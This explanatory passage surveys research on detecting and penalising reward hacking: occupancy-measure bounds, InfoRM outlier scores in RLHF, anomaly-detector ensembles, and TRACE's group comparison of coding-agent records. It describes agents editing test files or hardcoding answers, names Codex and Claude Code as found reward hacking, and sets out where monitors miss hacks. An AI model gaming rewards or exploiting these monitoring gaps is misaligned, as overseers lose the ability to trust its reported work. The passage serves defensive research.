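For any reward R, a policy's average reward is the sum of μ(s, a) × R(s, a) over all state-action pairs, where μ is the policy's occupancy measure. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore earn the same true reward, even if that reward is unknown. If the measures are close and the reward is bounded, the true rewards are close too. A small average difference in action probabilities does not guarantee this over a long rollout, so Laidlaw and colleagues prefer occupancy measures.

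Their reference is a *base policy*, which in traffic is a common model of human driving. Their definition of reward hacking requires that the hacking policy do worse than the base policy, and that the proxy correlate positively with the true reward over the states and actions of the base policy. The requirement on the proxy excludes rewards that were never reasonable, such as the true reward with its sign reversed.

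Mean velocity meets the condition because, with human-like driving, faster traffic goes with shorter commutes. Pan and colleagues found a negative correlation between the same two rewards, but measured it across rollouts of policies in training. Whether a proxy looks reasonable can therefore depend on which driving data is used to measure the correlation.

If r is the correlation under the base policy, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that:

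gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × [gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) χ²)]

Each gain is the increase in that reward over the base policy, measured in standard deviations of the reward under the base policy. The chi-squared divergence χ² is the sum of μ(s, a)² / μ_base(s, a) over all pairs, minus 1. Suppose r is 0.8 and a new policy's proxy reward is 2 standard deviations higher than the base policy's. If χ² is 9, the true reward must have risen by at least 0.25 standard deviations. If χ² is 16, the lower bound is −0.5, so the true reward could have risen or fallen.

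The inequality suggests a monitoring method that Polynomaly did not include, because a policy's distance from the base policy and its proxy gain can together sometimes show that the policy is an improvement. A negative bound, however, would not be evidence of hacking. To use this method, a developer would need to know r, which requires the true reward for a sample of the base policy's behaviour. People could collect these rewards while checking the base policy.

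The chi-squared divergence is very sensitive to states that the base policy rarely visits. Suppose human drivers spend 1% of their time stopped on the ramp and a hacking policy spends 90%. If we consider only whether the car is stopped, χ² is about 80 and the KL divergence is about 3.8. If human drivers were stopped only 0.1% of the time, χ² would rise to about 809 and the KL divergence only to about 5.9.

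In realistic environments there are too many states to compute these quantities directly. Laidlaw and colleagues train a discriminator network to tell the new policy's states and actions from the base policy's, and use its output to estimate the divergence. They update the discriminator and the policy in turn, so the estimate adapts as the policy changes. A developer could use the same kind of network to score a finished policy, given samples from that policy and the base policy.

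The table shows the median true reward over five training runs in the traffic, COVID and glucose environments. Higher (less negative) values are better. The penalties use the chi-squared divergence.

| Training method | Traffic (thousands) | COVID | Glucose (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy, no further training | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
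| Penalty on action probabilities | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 |
| Penalty on states and actions reached | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| Penalty on states reached | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 |
| Training on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

All the penalties prevented the collapse caused by training on the proxy alone. The penalty on action probabilities did almost as well as the best method in traffic, but did not improve on the base policy in COVID or glucose. In traffic and glucose, the penalty on states and actions achieved about 85% of the improvement that came from training on the true reward. It achieved only about 11% in COVID, where staying close to the base policy prevented collapse but also kept the policy far from the best one.

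These figures use the best penalty strength for each method, and choosing it required the true reward. The theorem provides a recommended strength based on r, and Laidlaw and colleagues found that occupancy penalties worked over a wider range of strengths than action penalties. A developer without the true reward would still find it harder to choose a strength than it looks from the table.

### A reward model's representation of a response

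Developers often train chatbots in three stages, a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They fine-tune a language model on example answers, train a reward model on people's preferences, and then use reinforcement learning to raise the scores the reward model gives the language model's answers.

In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) use the fine-tuned model's answers as the reference and compare later answers with them inside a specially trained reward model, InfoRM.

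A reward model turns each text into a list of numbers, its internal representation, and computes the reward from that. A standard reward model can pick up irrelevant cues such as length. InfoRM limits this by training the representation to maximise:

I(S; Y) − β I(X; S | Y)

Here X is the text, S the representation and Y the human preference. The first term measures how much information the representation contains about the preference. The second measures how much other information it contains about the text, and β sets how heavily training penalises this.

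To score an answer, Miao and colleagues compute its *Mahalanobis distance* from the reference answers:

D = √((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ))

The vector s represents the answer, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance matrix of the reference answers. The covariance matrix describes how much the reference answers vary in each direction, so a deviation counts for more in a direction where they vary little.

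Suppose the representation has two uncorrelated numbers, with standard deviations of 10 and 1 among the reference answers. One new answer differs from the mean only on the first number, by 10, and another differs only on the second, by 5. The first is farther away in ordinary distance, but its Mahalanobis distance is 1, compared with 5 for the second.

If the reference answers follow a multivariate normal distribution, D² follows a chi-squared distribution, so each answer's D² can be converted to a p-value, the probability that an answer from the reference distribution would lie at least as far out. In the example, the p-values are about 0.61 and 0.000004. Miao and colleagues flag answers below a threshold such as 0.01 and call the flagged share the *Mahalanobis outlier probability* (MOP). At that threshold, answers from the reference distribution should have a MOP of about 1%.

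The real distribution is only approximately normal, so Miao and colleagues discard reference answers outside a high-probability region before running the test. This could make the estimated spread too small, and the test would then flag more than 1% of ordinary answers.

They asked GPT-4 to label hacked answers without using the distance, by looking for excessive caution, off-target answers and wordy or repetitive text. They did this for four language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, on fifteen datasets in all. In their plots, the answers labelled as hacked lie much farther from the reference than other answers from the same trained model. MOP stays low early in reinforcement learning and later rises sharply.

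In a second check, GPT-4 compared the trained model's answers with the fine-tuned model's during training. With a standard reward model, the trained model's win rate fell late in training, which also suggests reward hacking. Both checks rely on GPT-4, so neither would catch hacking that GPT-4 misses. The main evidence for detection is visual, with no precision, recall or AUROC to compare with the Polynomaly results.

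The method depends heavily on the representation. In a standard reward model, outliers did not reliably correspond to hacked answers. Ordinary Euclidean distance also failed to separate hacked answers from the others, even inside InfoRM. A developer would have to train an InfoRM model to use the method, but that model could monitor a policy trained on a different reward model.

InfoRM's bottleneck could also hide some hacks. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes how a flawed proxy can give a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same score. If the bottleneck has discarded the information that distinguishes the two, their representations may also be close.

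Miao and colleagues also subtracted the Mahalanobis distance from the reward during training. Policies trained this way had consistently low MOP, but that is weak evidence against hacking because training directly reduced the distance used to calculate MOP. The GPT-4 comparisons between this penalty and the usual KL penalty, both used with InfoRM on Llama 2 7B, are better evidence. The distance penalty won 57% of comparisons and lost 13% on prompts about helpfulness, and won 30% and lost 24% on prompts about avoiding harm.

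### Rewards and actions in an episode

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, combined six detectors and tested them across 15 environments, including Atari games and simulated robots. Three experts labelled 2,156 episodes, of which 21.3% contained hacking. The combined system had 78.4% precision and 81.7% recall. If those rates applied to the whole labelled set, the system would catch about 375 of the 459 hacked episodes and wrongly flag about 103 of the other 1,697.

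One of the six is an Isolation Forest, a standard anomaly detector. It repeatedly splits the data at random values until each case is separated from the rest, and unusual cases tend to need fewer splits. Shihab and colleagues gave it ten statistics about the rewards in each episode, such as their variance, trend and number of sudden jumps. They set the threshold at the 90th percentile of the training scores, so the detector flags a tenth of the training episodes however many contain hacking. It had 72.1% precision and 74.8% recall on reward tampering, the category it was meant for.

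Another detector, closer to the 2022 approach, learns from normal episodes how likely each action is after the previous two, and flags improbable sequences. It doesn't need the true reward or the trusted policy's probabilities. Its AUROC was 79.8% on "objective misalignment", a category of unusual behaviour patterns that made up 18.7% of the hacked cases.

The 78.4% and 81.7% figures are not comparable with Polynomaly's results, because two of the system's six detectors use the true reward. One compares the ratio of proxy reward to true reward with its usual value, and the other checks for a fall in the correlation between the two rewards. Removing either one lowered the system's F-1 score from 0.800 to about 0.76, a larger drop than removing any of the other four caused. Removing the Isolation Forest lowered it only to 0.792.

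Shihab and colleagues also tested general anomaly detectors on the same task, and these are a fairer comparison:

| Detector | Precision | Recall | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that reconstructs normal episodes | 72.4% | 67.1% | 71.2% |
| Isolation Forest alone | 70.1% | 64.5% | 68.9% |
| One-class support vector machine | 68.7% | 62.3% | 67.1% |
| All six detectors combined | 78.4% | 81.7% | 80.8% |

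The first three AUROC figures are similar to the averages of the 2022 detectors, which ranged from about 68% to 73%. The similarity may be a coincidence, because the environments, types of hacking and units of comparison all differ. Still, these figures are not evidence that general anomaly detectors had become much better at catching reward hacking.

The paper has some inconsistencies. It gives the combined system's AUROC as 80.8% in one place and 86.3% in another. It also describes all 2,156 labelled episodes as free of hacking when explaining how the reconstruction network was trained.

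A revised version of the paper appeared in January 2026 under a new title, *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*. Stress-testing an evaluator generally means changing an output in ways that shouldn't affect its quality, such as reformatting an answer, and checking whether the score changes. Such a test compares two versions of the same output, without using a trusted policy.

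The 2025 version has no stress test, but it and the revision both report 2,156 episodes of reinforcement learning and a 54.6% reduction in hacking. The 2025 version attributes the reduction to a combination of techniques, including rebalancing rewards and adversarial training, while the revision attributes it to "closed-loop mitigation". The revision adds 1,200 cases from language models. It is hard to know how much of the performance comes from the stress test until an independent group reproduces the results.

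### The odd record in a group

Long records of coding agents' work are hard to summarise in a few statistics, so in TRACE, Deshpande and colleagues gave language models the full records. They showed each model one, five or ten records at a time, and the model could compare each record only with the others in its group.

GPT-5.2's gain from 45% to 63% looks more substantial given that a detector that called every record benign would score about 33% on the same measure. Kimi K2 Thinking reached only 37% when it read records one at a time, but still beat Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Claude Opus 4.5 never flagged a benign record in that setting, but scored poorly because it missed so many hacks. Its score rose by 34 percentage points when it read records in groups of ten.

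Deshpande and colleagues also measured how often the detectors identified the right type of hack. Most of the improvement came from giving the detectors five records instead of one, and ten records added little more. The detectors did well on test tampering, where the evidence is in the code, but much worse on hacks that depend on intent or context, such as using leaked information.

Deshpande and colleagues read the detectors' reasoning and found that detectors tended to call a bad solution benign if the user in the record had accepted it. Detectors also gave too much credit to agents that were open about their shortcuts. They often treated hacks as ordinary poor engineering, even when the group contained examples for contrast.

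The group format imitates a common training method in which a model makes several attempts at each task, so a developer using that method already has a group to compare. However, detection in TRACE was worst when only a quarter of the group was benign. During real training, a successful hack earns more reward and spreads, so normal attempts would become scarce as the hacking became serious. A fixed reference, such as records from an earlier, trusted model, would avoid this.

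TRACE may also be harder than everyday monitoring because Claude Opus 4.5 generated the records under instructions to make the hacks subtle. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) tested agents on programming problems where the agents could cheat by hardcoding answers or editing the test files. They found that a language model judge with no comparison group was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and that adding hidden tests improved detection only slightly.

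### How training and evaluation use a reference

In RLHF, distance from a reference model is already a standard part of training. Developers commonly maximise:

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The score r(x, y) is the reward model's rating of answer y to prompt x, and π_ref is the reference model, usually the model from before reinforcement learning. With β set to 0.1, an answer loses one point of reward if the new model produces it about 22,000 times as often as the reference model does.

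Laidlaw and colleagues tested this penalty using a larger reward model as the true reward. The reference model scored 16.37. Training without a penalty lowered the score to 9.16, while training with the KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and training with the chi-squared version raised it to 16.94. They did not train directly on the larger reward model because they had found that a policy could hack it too.

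For a chatbot that gives a single answer, comparing action probabilities is equivalent to comparing occupancy measures. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two to differ for models that hold long conversations or use tools. For example, a coding agent that edits a test file early on may then take ordinary steps in a situation that a trusted agent would never have reached.

Training already computes the KL divergence, so a developer could also monitor it as a warning sign. But like the 2022 scores, it rises even when the model improves.

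Evaluators of coding agents can look for reward hacking directly, without measuring distance from a trusted model. Gabor and colleagues did so with hidden tests, language model judges and a check for edits to the test files, and compared these methods with human review. They found explicit reward hacking by OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, and misaligned behaviour by those two and Google's Gemini CLI.
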